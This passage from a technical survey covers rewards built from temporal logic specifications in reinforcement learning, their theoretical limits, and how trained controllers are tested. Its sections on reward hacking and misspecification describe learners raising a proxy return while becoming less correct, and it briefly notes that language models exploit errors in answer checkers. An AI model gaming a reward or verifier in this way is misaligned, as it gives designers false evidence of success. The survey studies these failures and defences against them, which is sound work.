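A reward for each visit to an accepting state could add up to any amount. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, keep the return between 0 and 1 by using two discount factors:

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} 1-\gamma_B & \text{accepting} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad \text{discount} = \begin{cases} \gamma_B & \text{accepting} \\ \gamma & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

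A run that is in an accepting state from the start and stays there earns $(1-\gamma_B)(1+\gamma_B+\gamma_B^2+\dots) = 1$. If the output leaves the band after 100 committed steps, the run violates the formula but still earns $1-\gamma_B^{100}$. This reward is 0.63 with $\gamma_B = 0.99$ and about 0.01 with $\gamma_B = 0.9999$.

Bozkurt and colleagues proved that, for any fixed policy, the expected return approaches the satisfaction probability as both factors approach 1, provided that $\gamma$ gets there faster:

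$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B} \to 0$$

This condition matters for tasks in which the plant must keep returning to some region. Suppose a run visits an accepting state every ten steps forever, which satisfies the Büchi condition. With $\gamma_B = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.9999$, its return, counted from a visit, is 0.92. If both factors are 0.99, the return is only 0.10, because it then measures the share of time spent in accepting states.

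They also proved that for any plant with finitely many states, there is a threshold below 1, which depends on the plant, above which the policy with the highest return also has the highest satisfaction probability. Suppose a gentle command always brings the output into the band after 20 steps. A hard command does so in one step in 90% of runs, but in the other 10% it trips a cut-out that keeps the output outside the band permanently. If the output stays in the band once it enters and committing takes one step, the expected returns are as follows.

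| Command | Satisfaction probability | Return | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 1 | $\gamma^{21}$ | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Hard | 0.9 | $0.9\,\gamma^2$ | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The gentle command ranks first only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.9945. If the command needed 2,000 steps, the threshold would be about 0.99995. A designer who does not know how slow the safest route is cannot tell whether a given discount factor is high enough.

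Bozkurt and colleagues used $\gamma_B = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.99999$ in their experiments. In one experiment, a simulated robot on a small grid had to enter a safe cell and stay there without touching an unsafe one. The robot sometimes slipped sideways, so the shortest route carried a 20% risk. After 100,000 training runs, the learned policy took a longer route that avoided the unsafe cells with probability 1.

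Hahn and colleagues end runs at random instead of using a second discount factor. Each visit to an accepting state has a small chance of ending the run with a reward. A run that visits accepting states forever is certain to end with the reward, and a run that makes only a few visits probably gets nothing. As the chance of ending approaches zero, the probability of receiving the reward approaches the satisfaction probability. Bozkurt and colleagues object that, without proper discounting, Q-learning may give wrong estimates in this scheme. For example, if all the estimates start at 1, the updates may never lower them.

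Hasanbeig and colleagues consider formulas with several sets of accepting states, such as one for visiting a target and another for visiting a user. The learner earns a fixed reward for entering a set, but must visit all the others before it can earn the reward for that set again. Their theorem is that the policy with the highest expected return also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. They allow any discount factor from 0 to 1, including 1, and stress that their algorithm trains in episodes of limited length.

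That claim appears too strong. Suppose a robot must keep visiting two regions in turn. One policy reaches the next region every 5 steps, but in 10% of runs it gets stuck before the first visit. Another takes 10 steps per visit and never gets stuck. The first policy's expected return is at least 1.8 times the second's for every discount factor between 0 and 1, although its satisfaction probability is only 0.9. With a discount factor of 1, the ratio is also 1.8 in, for example, a 1,000-step episode. Total reward grows with the number of visits, so speed can make up for failed runs. Bozkurt and colleagues' reward avoids this because the return of any single run is at most 1.

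### Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite automaton that issues rewards as it tracks progress on a task. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states $U$, a starting state $u_0$, a rule for moving to the next state, and a reward function for each state. An ordinary reward function is a reward machine with a single state. For "visit A, then B", a designer could use three states, "A not yet visited", "B still to come" and "done", and issue a reward on entering the last. The learner observes the machine's state together with the plant's, as in the product.

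A machine with finitely many states can count steps up to a fixed limit, but STL requirements may use real-valued time, and several deadlines may run at once. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, August 2026) extends reward machines to handle both. The method translates the formula into an alternating timed automaton, which has a clock and two kinds of branching. For an "or", the controller chooses a branch, as it does when it commits. For an "and", the automaton splits into copies, and every copy must accept.

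One example is a recovery requirement that the output eventually reach a region and, whenever it leaves, return within 1 time unit. One copy of the automaton monitors the output throughout. Each time the output leaves the region, a second copy starts with its clock at zero. This second copy accepts if the output returns in time and rejects otherwise. The learner's state therefore contains a list of running clocks instead of the whole recent history.

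The copies' weights sum to 1, and the reward at each step is a constant $r$ times the total weight of the copies in accepting states. Bozkurt and colleagues also soften the predicates, so an output near the edge of the region counts as partly inside and partly outside. The table follows their worked example, with a region from 3 to 5 and $r = 0.1$. The controller commits at step 1, and the next three observations come 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3 time units apart.

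| Step | Output | Share inside | Still watching | On a timer | Back in time | Too late | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | not used | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

At step 2, 0.4 of the weight counts as having left the region. Half of it returns to the watching state, and the other half starts a timer. Part of this weight is still on the timer at step 4, when the clock reads 1.2, so 0.1 of the total weight is permanently rejected. But the output was inside the region or on its edge from step 2 onwards, so with exact predicates no timer would have started and every reward would have been 0.10. The softened version therefore favours runs that stay away from the edge, and does not count satisfaction alone. The paper also tests a version with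 exact predicates.

### What a cumulative reward of 1 guarantees

Bozkurt and colleagues proved that a policy with an expected return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. No run can earn more than 1, so the expected return can be 1 only if practically every run receives the full reward at every step.

The guarantee covers only policies whose return is exactly 1. The paper describes the return as a lower bound on the satisfaction probability but proves this only for a return of 1, and splitting the weight between parts of a formula appears to break the bound for lower returns. Suppose a formula has two parts, each with half the weight. A policy that always satisfies the first part and always violates the second can earn close to 0.5, although it never satisfies the formula. A policy that satisfies the whole formula in 40% of runs and violates both parts in the rest would earn about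 0.4 and rank lower. Choosing the policy with the higher return would then leave violation of the second part as a residual failure.

Many tasks also make a return of 1 impossible. If the output must first travel to a region, the part of the formula that requires the visit adds no reward on the way. The paper's experiments had this problem. They used five simulated systems, including a cart with a pole and several robot arms. A position signal that started around zero had to go above 3, then below −3, and always stay between −6 and 6. The full version also required the signal to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of each visit to a target region. The guarantee therefore cannot apply to any policy in these experiments.

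Bozkurt and colleagues trained for 400,000 steps with five random seeds and evaluated the policies on 100 runs at a time. They compared their method with networks that received robustness as a reward at every step and used either the last 5, 50 or 500 observations or a learned memory. On the simpler task, both versions of the reward machine reached a satisfaction rate of 1 and beat the baselines on every system except one robot arm, where the baselines were competitive. On the full task, the paper describes the reward machines' satisfaction rates as "optimal or near-optimal", while the baselines did much worse than on the simpler task. Softening the predicates barely changed the satisfaction rate but usually raised the robustness.

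The paper reports these rates as learning curves, without a table of final values. It smooths the curves by replacing each point with the highest value nearby, which makes all methods look somewhat better than they were. The baselines differ from the new method in reward and memory. Training a network on robustness with the automaton's clocks as input would have shown which difference mattered more.

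The list of clocks can grow without limit if many deadlines overlap. Bozkurt and colleagues capped it at 50 entries, and any weight that does not fit counts as rejected. They also used a single discount factor of 0.99 instead of the two their theory requires, so the reward favoured quick success as well as likely success.

### Why no finite amount of training is enough

Automaton-based rewards can lead to the best policy with unlimited training. Yang and colleagues asked whether a finite number of training steps can guarantee a good policy. They required an algorithm to find, with a chosen confidence, a policy whose satisfaction probability is within a chosen distance of the best possible. The number of training steps could depend on the size of the plant but not on its unknown transition probabilities. They proved that such an algorithm exists for an LTL formula if and only if some fixed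 number of initial steps always determines whether a run satisfies the formula. This rules out every formula with an infinite horizon, including "eventually reach the goal" and "always avoid the obstacle".

A pair of almost identical plants explains the result. Both start in the same state and accept two commands. In one plant, the first command leads to the goal with a small probability $p$ at each step, and the second leads to a dead end with the same probability. In the other plant, the commands are swapped. Until the learner has seen the plant leave its starting state, it can only guess which command is right. To choose correctly with probability at least $1-\delta$ in both plants, it needs at least

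$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

steps. For 90% confidence, that is about 1,600 steps if $p$ is 0.001 and 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since the learner does not know $p$, no number is large enough for every plant.

Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms on this task, including Bozkurt and colleagues' 2019 method, and the number of steps needed rose sharply as $p$ fell. The theorem means that unless a designer knows something else about the plant, they cannot rely on the length of training as evidence that the policy is nearly the best, although learning may still succeed on a particular plant.

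### Limits on translating a formula into rewards

Alur and colleagues studied whether a specification can be translated into a reward when the designer must fix the reward and the discount factor without knowing the plant's transition probabilities. They proved that for "eventually reach the goal", no discounted reward guarantees that the policy with the highest return also has the highest satisfaction probability. This happens because, for any discount factor below 1, there is a plant in which the safest route takes so long that a riskier one has a higher return. The result holds even if the reward depends on the entire history, and the proof also covers "always stay safe".

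Alur and colleagues proved that for these two kinds of requirement, no translation to discounted rewards can guarantee that every policy with a nearly optimal return also has a nearly optimal probability of satisfying the requirement, even if the translation adds states to the plant, as the product does. Learners rarely find the exact optimum, so this result may matter more in practice than the one about optimal policies.

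Average rewards avoid part of the difficulty. For "eventually reach the goal", a reward machine can issue 0 at every step before the goal and 1 at every step afterwards. The long-run average is 1 if the plant reaches the goal, however late, and 0 if it never does. In the earlier example, the gentle command earns 1 and the hard command 0.9, however long the route. A similar machine works for "always stay safe".

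However, average rewards fail for "visit the region infinitely often" if the reward machine depends only on the labels. Visiting the region once every million steps satisfies the formula but hardly affects the average. So a policy that stays in the region in 99% of runs and never reaches it in the rest can get a higher average reward than one that visits it rarely but in every run. Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine designed around the states and commands of a particular plant could do better. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) continues this work for tasks that never end.

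### Ways around these limits

For many controllers, the simplest solution is a finite horizon. The six-trace specification covers only ten seconds, so eleven samples are enough to determine whether a run satisfies it, and Yang and colleagues' impossibility result does not apply. The designer can add a clock and a record of any violation to the state, leave out discounting, and give a reward of 1 only at the end of a run that satisfies the specification. The expected return then equals the probability of satisfaction.

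A finite horizon also helps if random disturbances make eventual failure certain. In one of Hasanbeig and colleagues' experiments, the robot carried out the wrong command 20% of the time and always had some chance of hitting an obstacle. Over an endless run, every policy had a satisfaction probability of 0, so a designer could not use this measure to distinguish good policies from bad ones. If a controller has a one-in-a-million chance of failure at each step, its satisfaction probability is 0 for an endless run but 99% for 10,000 steps. The designer still has to choose a horizon that covers the real period of use, since a correct ten-second run does not show that the controller will work correctly afterward.

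Another option is to assume more about the plant. Yang and colleagues cite a method that gives a guarantee if the designer can state the smallest nonzero transition probability. They also cite one that bounds how far its policy may be from the best, although the bound may be 1, which is useless.

Some researchers change the logic instead. Discounted LTL gives later events less weight, which makes the objective easier to learn but changes its meaning. Rewards like those of Hahn and Bozkurt make a similar change whenever their discount factors or ending probabilities are fixed. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) treats these rewards as proxies because they agree with LTL on every plant only in the limit, and not at any actual setting.

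None of these changes solves the problem of sparse rewards. Bansal reports that learners do poorly if they earn a reward only for satisfying the whole specification, because they rarely receive one. Even rewards for accepting states can arrive late. Hahn, Perez and colleagues note in a second paper, *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020), that their earlier scheme needs long training runs for this reason, and they propose a reshaped reward that arrives sooner.

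Many methods also reward progress through the automaton, such as reaching the first of two goals. This gives the learner feedback earlier, but it can lead to a dead end. In Bansal's example, a robot has to reach one of two rooms and then a third. An obstacle blocks the way to the first room, so the learner goes to the second, which has no direct path to the third. Compositional methods split the specification into smaller tasks, train a policy for each, and then plan a route through them. The planner can choose the first room despite the obstacle because it also accounts for how likely the robot is to reach the third room from there.

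## When a higher reward means a less correct controller

Trace C earns a higher squared-error return than D, although C overshoots and D is correct. A learner that moves from D to C therefore raises its return and makes the controller worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of such cases. Two rewards are hackable, for a given plant and set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

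$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Let $J_1$ be the squared-error return and $J_2$ the probability of meeting the specification. Moving from D to C raises $J_1$ by 0.2525 and lowers $J_2$ from 1 to 0, so the pair is hackable.

A move between traces with equal returns does not count as hacking. The overshoot penalty that counts only the part above 1.1 gives C −0.1 and the other five traces 0. No move among the six traces raises this return and turns a correct trace into an incorrect one, so this pair is unhackable. But a perfect learner could still produce A, which never leaves 0, because A ties for the highest return. Unhackability means only that raising the return never makes the controller less correct, so a policy with the highest return can still have residual failures.

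Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show how easily a simplified reward becomes hackable. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth 1 point to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. An omission is harmless only if the omitted items are together worth no more than any single remaining item.

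### Why unhackable pairs are rare

The overshoot penalty above becomes hackable once the controller can choose its trace at random. A policy that yields D in 90% of runs and C in 10% has an average return of −0.01, while a policy that always yields A has a return of 0. Replacing the first policy with the second raises the return but lowers the satisfaction probability from 0.9 to 0.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Their theorem covers any set that contains some policy and all policies whose command probabilities differ only slightly from it. Two rewards are unhackable on such a set only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

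The proof uses the fact that the expected return is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ gives command $a$ in state $s$. We can treat these visit counts as the coordinates of the policy. Policies with equal returns then lie on parallel flat slices of the space. If the slices of two rewards are tilted against each other, some small change in the visit counts raises one return and lowers the other.

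Considering only policies with close to the best return, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not help, because either set still contains policies that differ slightly in every direction. However, Skalse and colleagues argued that for any reward and almost any finite set of policies, there is another non-constant reward that ranks the policies differently and is unhackable with the first.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second result, which fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line. The visit counts of two policies always do, so the result fails when C and D are the only choices. Any reward that distinguishes them then either agrees with the specification or reverses it. The main theorem still holds, and the paper proves it again by another method.

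A designer who picks one of a few hundred saved networks chooses from a finite set, but the learner moves through a continuous range of policies during training. The result for finite sets guarantees only that some unhackable reward exists, and the designer's reward may be hackable. Both theorems assume finitely many states and commands.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the idea to simulators. Two simulators are exploitable if one policy beats another in the first simulator and loses to it in the second, under the same reward. The tokamak controllers may be an example, since the one trained on the narrow reward beat the baseline in simulation but did worse on the real machine. For rewards between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ can occur if

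$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} < \sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the largest error in the simulator's probabilities for the next state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, ruling out reversals of more than 1 point requires $\delta$ to be below 0.0001.

### How often a nearly optimal policy can fail

Even with a hackable pair, a designer may be able to limit how often a policy close to the best return violates the specification. Suppose the plant is deterministic and every run starts from the same state. Let $G^*$ be the highest return of any run, and suppose every violating run returns at least $c$ less, with $c > 0$. If a policy violates the specification with probability $p$, its expected return satisfies

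$$J \le (1-p)\,G^* + p\,(G^* - c) = G^* - pc$$

If the policy is within $e$ of the best return, then $J \ge G^* - e$, so

$$p \le \frac{e}{c}$$

With the squared error and the two added penalties, D had the best return of the six traces, and B, the best trace that violated the specification, was 0.0365 behind. A policy within 0.01 of the best return therefore violates the specification in at most 27% of runs, and a policy that produces B in 27% of runs and D in the rest reaches that limit. A policy that falls short by 0.0365 or more, which is less than 3% of D's total penalty, could violate the specification in every run.

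The value of $c$ depends on the reward. A reward of 1 for satisfying the specification and 0 otherwise has $c = 1$, so if the shortfall is 0.01, at most 1% of runs fail. With robustness as the return, $c$ is at least the best attainable robustness, which is 0.05 in the example. This gives the same lower bound on the probability of satisfying the specification as the earlier calculation from mean robustness. With squared error alone, the best run is C, so no positive $c$ exists.

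There is also no positive $c$ if the best correct run lies at the edge of what the specification allows. If that run peaks at 1.1 and the plant also allows slightly higher peaks, some violating runs return almost as much. A fixed penalty for any violation restores the gap. Subtracting 10 points from every violating trace under squared error would put C 9.75 points below D, and a shortfall of 0.1 would then allow only about 1% of runs to fail. But the shortfall may also grow, because a fixed penalty gives the learner less guidance.

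In Wang and colleagues' cruise-control task, the bound doesn't limit how often the learner violates the specification. The learner's return was 0.12 below the optimiser's, while an offset of 0.27 m lost about 0.065 points. If the specification forbids such an offset, $c$ is at most about 0.065, so $e/c$ is at least 1.8, and a bound above 1 allows a violation in every run. For the bound to guarantee violations in at most 1% of runs, the learner would have to come within 0.00065 points of the optimiser's return of −9.12.

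Random disturbances weaken the bound further. It still holds if $G^*$ is the highest return of any possible run, but then even the best policy falls short of $G^*$ whenever the disturbances are unfavorable, so $e$ may never be small.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

In the cases so far, the designer could in principle have chosen a better reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that for some tasks, no suitable reward exists that depends only on the present state, the command and the next state. A task can be, for example, a set of acceptable policies, which a reward expresses if all the acceptable policies share the highest return and every other policy earns less.

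Their smallest example has two states and two commands, and the acceptable policies are those that use each command in exactly one state. For example, suppose a plant alternates between day and night and has two pumps. To spread the wear, the controller should run one pump by day and the other by night, but it doesn't matter which pump runs when. Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the rewards for running pump 1 and pump 2 at night.

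- Running pump 1 by day and pump 2 by night must beat running pump 1 all the time, so $b_2 > b_1$.
- Running pump 2 by day and pump 1 by night must beat running pump 2 all the time, so $b_1 > b_2$.

No rewards satisfy both conditions. The daytime rewards cancel in each comparison, and discounting changes both sides by the same factor. Abel and colleagues show that changing the plant's transition probabilities does not help either. A similar task is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

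The designer can solve the pump problem by adding the last pump used to the state and rewarding each switch. This is the same remedy as adding a timer for a deadline.

For a finite plant with known transition probabilities, Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It only has to compare each acceptable policy with the unacceptable ones that differ from it in a single state. They applied it to random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three commands. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and their share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

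They also found tasks that a reward can express in each of several plants, but that no single reward can express in all of them. A designer who trains one controller for several plants, or who does not know the plant exactly, may therefore have no reward that works. Alur and colleagues' limits on translating temporal logic into rewards have a similar cause, since there too the designer must fix the reward without knowing the transition probabilities. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions for when a reward can express tasks in three more classes, including multi-objective and risk-sensitive tasks.

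### Sudden drops as learners improve

The theorems show that a higher return can mean a less correct controller, but they don't show how often this happens. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed rewards for four simulated systems. They trained policies on each flawed reward and scored them with a separate "true" reward. In the main experiments, they varied the size of the neural network because larger networks can represent more complicated policies.

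| System | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward fell with larger networks | Drop was sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Road traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Road traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Road traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic response | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
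| Epidemic response | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Video game | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Video game | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic task, the policy controlled cars that had to join a busy highway from an on-ramp. With smaller networks, the cars merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. With larger networks, the cars stopped on the ramp. Average speed rose because most cars were already on the highway and no longer had to slow down, but the stopped cars never arrived. A requirement that every car eventually join the highway would have caught this failure.

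The six traces can reproduce such a drop. Suppose a weak learner finds only A, D and F, and settles on D. A better learner also finds C and settles on that instead. The squared-error return rises by only 0.25, but the controller goes from always meeting the specification to never meeting it. Testing only the weaker learner would not have revealed this failure.

Checking the correlation between the two rewards would not have reliably revealed the problem either. In most of Pan and colleagues' tests, the proxy and true rewards were strongly positively correlated, even for policies that scored badly on the true reward. Of the tasks they tested, only the traffic task that replaced commuting time with average speed showed a negative correlation.

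Training length and action precision also affected the true reward. In the video game, larger networks did no harm, but with longer training both rewards rose at first and then the true reward fell. In a traffic task, letting the policy choose its acceleration more precisely lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward roughly unchanged. Upgrading to a more precise actuator could therefore expose a flaw in a reward that had seemed to work.

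Pan and colleagues also tested detectors that compare a policy's commands with those of a trusted policy. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would score 50%.

A designer could dispute Pan and colleagues' choice of true rewards. In the glucose task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they took the cost of treatment as the true objective. A later paper by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan used the same simulator but took the patient's health as the true objective, with a proxy that prioritized the cost of insulin.

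### Goodhart's law and when to stop training

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for one form of this, in which the true return first rises and then falls as training on a proxy reward continues. They used small artificial environments such as grids and trees. For each one, they drew a true reward at random and blended it with a second random reward to make a series of increasingly inaccurate proxies.

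The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, which produced 30,400 data points. Under Skalse and colleagues' theorem, almost every pair of rewards is hackable, so many hackable pairs evidently don't cause this fall during training. However, the 19.3% figure comes from random rewards in small environments, so it is not an estimate for rewards that engineers design.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop using visit counts. The visit counts of all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. Training on the proxy first moves through this solid in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. If this direction is less than 90° from the one that raises the true return fastest, both returns rise. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face. The new direction still raises the proxy return but may lower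 the true one.

This picture leads to a rule for when to stop training. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most $\theta$. A step at an angle $\phi$ to the proxy direction raises every true reward within that range if $\phi + \theta < 90°$, which is the same as $\cos\phi > \sin\theta$. The designer can calculate $\cos\phi$ from the gain in proxy return per unit of change in the visit counts. Training should therefore stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

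$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i)}{\lVert F^{\pi_{i+1}} - F^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin\theta\,\lVert R \rVert$$

Here $\lVert R \rVert$ is the length of the proxy reward, written as a list of numbers and restricted to directions in which visit counts can change. With $\theta = 30°$, training stops when the gain per unit of change falls below half its maximum. (The paper's pseudocode prints the comparison the wrong way round.)

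The rule prevented the drop in every experiment, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It stops as soon as any true reward within the angle might fall, even if the actual reward would have kept rising. If the designer underestimates the angle, the guarantee no longer holds. The visit counts are also hard to compute for a large plant, and estimates from sample runs are noisy.

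Stopping early could prevent the overshoot in trace C, but it would not have helped the cruise-control learner. That learner had optimised its reward too little, so stopping earlier could have left a larger offset.

### Staying close to a trusted controller

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider Skalse and colleagues' definition too restrictive because hardly any useful proxy meets it. Their own definition starts from a base policy, which for a control engineer might be an existing PID controller. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the states the base policy visits and the commands it issues there. Reward hacking occurs if a policy trained on such a proxy earns a lower true return than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses this definition.

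The definition suggests penalising a new policy for visiting states and commands that are rare under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

$$\frac{\text{true gain}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\text{proxy gain}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The gains are improvements over the base policy in average reward per step. The two $\sigma$ terms are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy, and $r$ is the correlation between those rewards. The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how much the new policy's distribution of states and commands differs from the base policy's. If $r = 0.9$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, a proxy gain of more than 0.44 standard deviations guarantees that the true return has risen.

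They tested this penalty in three of the simulators that Pan and colleagues used. The table shows the median true return over five training runs, with traffic and glucose returns in thousands.

| System | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
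| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy alone made all three systems much worse than the base policy, which supports Pan and colleagues' finding that such failures can be severe. With the penalty, all three improved on the base policy.

Language models trained on automatic scores have the same problem. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one on scores from a small neural network, and its score from a larger network fell from 16.37 to 9.16. In other training methods, a program checks each answer, for example by running tests on code. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) discusses errors in such checkers and cites several studies of models that exploit them. If a checker accepts a wrong answer, that answer earns as much as a correct one, so there is no positive $c$ and even a perfect return does not rule out the wrong answer.

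The more common form of penalty compares the two policies' commands and ignores the states they lead to. It worked less well in all three control systems and failed to improve on the base policy for epidemic response and glucose. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step issues almost the same commands as the base policy, but the patient's glucose gradually drifts far outside the healthy range. A designer who wants to keep a new controller close to an old one should therefore compare the resulting traces as well as the commands.

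The results in the table use the penalty weight that gave the best true return, but a designer who cannot measure the true return could not choose the weight this way. The penalty also discourages good policies that differ greatly from the base policy. In the epidemic task, the penalised policy improved only about a tenth as much as the policy trained on the true reward.

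## Checking the trained controller and its specification

The return cannot reveal a violation that the reward does not penalise. It may even rise as the controller becomes incorrect, as it does when a learner trained on squared error moves from D to C. More test runs scored with the same reward would only confirm the higher return, so the designer has to write the intended property as a separate formula and check each test run against it.

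This also applies if the reward came from a formula. Summed or averaged robustness can be high even when some runs violate the formula, so a test should compute the exact, unsmoothed robustness of every run and check the lowest value.

### Searching for a run that fails

Falsification is a search for an input that makes a system violate its specification. The input is anything the controller does not choose, such as the acceleration of the car in front or the steam flowing into the condenser. Song and colleagues describe the basic loop:

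1. Choose an input signal for a whole run, at first at random.
2. Simulate the plant and controller with this input and record the trace.
3. Compute the robustness of the trace.
4. If the robustness is negative, stop and report the input as a counterexample.
5. Otherwise, use the scores so far to choose an input that might score lower, and return to step 2 until the budget of simulations runs out.

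The loop needs no knowledge of how the controller works, so it works the same way for a neural network and a PID controller. The search uses robustness values to choose what to try next. Suppose load disturbances of size 1, 2 and 3 lead to robustness values of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.02. All three runs pass, but robustness falls as the disturbance grows, so a larger disturbance may be worth trying. The search also has the weaknesses of robustness, such as its dependence on the units of each condition.

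Most falsifiers choose the input for a whole run in advance. Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a second learner to choose the input step by step while observing the system's response. For a requirement "always $\varphi$", its reward at each step is

$$r_t = e^{-\rho_t} - 1$$

where $\rho_t$ is the robustness of $\varphi$ at that step. Apart from the constant, this is Aksaray and colleagues' exponential reward with $\beta = 1$ and the sign reversed, so the second learner earns most when the system comes closest to failure.

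The tests used a simulated automatic transmission, with 20 searches per requirement and at most 200 simulations per search. For the requirement that the car never exceed a certain speed, the two learning algorithms found a violation in 65% and 100% of searches, while two conventional search methods never found one. For a requirement about staying in first gear after shifting into it, one of the conventional methods found a violation in 85% of searches, compared with 75% and 10% for the learning algorithms. These figures use each method's best time step, so a designer who does not know the best setting should expect lower rates.

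A falsifier that finds no violation does not prove that the controller is correct. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) contrasts falsification with formal verification, which aims to prove that every possible run satisfies the specification.

### What a series of successful runs can prove

Random testing does provide a guarantee, but only about the failure rate. If a controller fails in a share $p$ of runs, it passes $N$ independent runs with probability $(1-p)^N$. With $p = 0.03$ and $N = 100$, this probability is about 4.8%. After 100 runs without a failure, the designer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. In general, the bound is

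$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

To show that fewer than one run in a million fails, the designer would need about three million runs without a failure.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, by Krasowski, Akella and colleagues, applies a version of this bound to robustness. Let $\rho^*$ be the lowest robustness in $N$ test runs. With confidence of at least $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$, at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of all runs have robustness $\rho^*$ or higher. For example, if the lowest robustness in 100 runs is 0.02, the designer can be about 95% confident that at least 97% of all runs have robustness 0.02 or higher. The bound holds for any STL formula and does not depend on the size of the neural network.

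The test runs must be independent and come from the same distribution as the runs the controller will face in use. A designer who tests a controller on a hundred calm days learns little about how it will behave in a storm. The designer must also choose the controller before the test. Suppose a designer tests 1,000 controllers that each fail in 3% of runs. About 48 of them will pass 100 runs by luck, but they will still fail in 3% of runs in use, so a controller chosen from among them needs a new test on fresh runs.

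Krasowski and colleagues first test a trusted controller with random disturbances added to its commands, then test it again with a learner adjusting those commands within the same limits. The second test is necessary because a learner does not choose its adjustments at random. It might push in the same direction at every step, which random disturbances would almost never do for a whole run.

### Learned and classical controllers on nine systems

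Song and colleagues applied both random testing and falsification to their benchmark of nine systems. Each system came with a classical controller, and they used several algorithms to train learned controllers for it. They ran every controller on 100 random input signals, then used four falsifiers to search for violations of the hard safety requirements, with 30 trials per controller and up to 300 simulations per trial.

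In the random runs, the PID controllers for the steam condenser and the water tank violated hard safety because their outputs oscillated and briefly overshot. The learned controllers for both systems had no such overshoot. The condenser's reward amplified small errors once the pressure was nearly steady, which addresses the problem of a penalty being almost flat near the reference. However, Song and colleagues selected the best learned controllers from many variants and used the classical controllers as supplied, so a better-tuned PID controller might also have passed.

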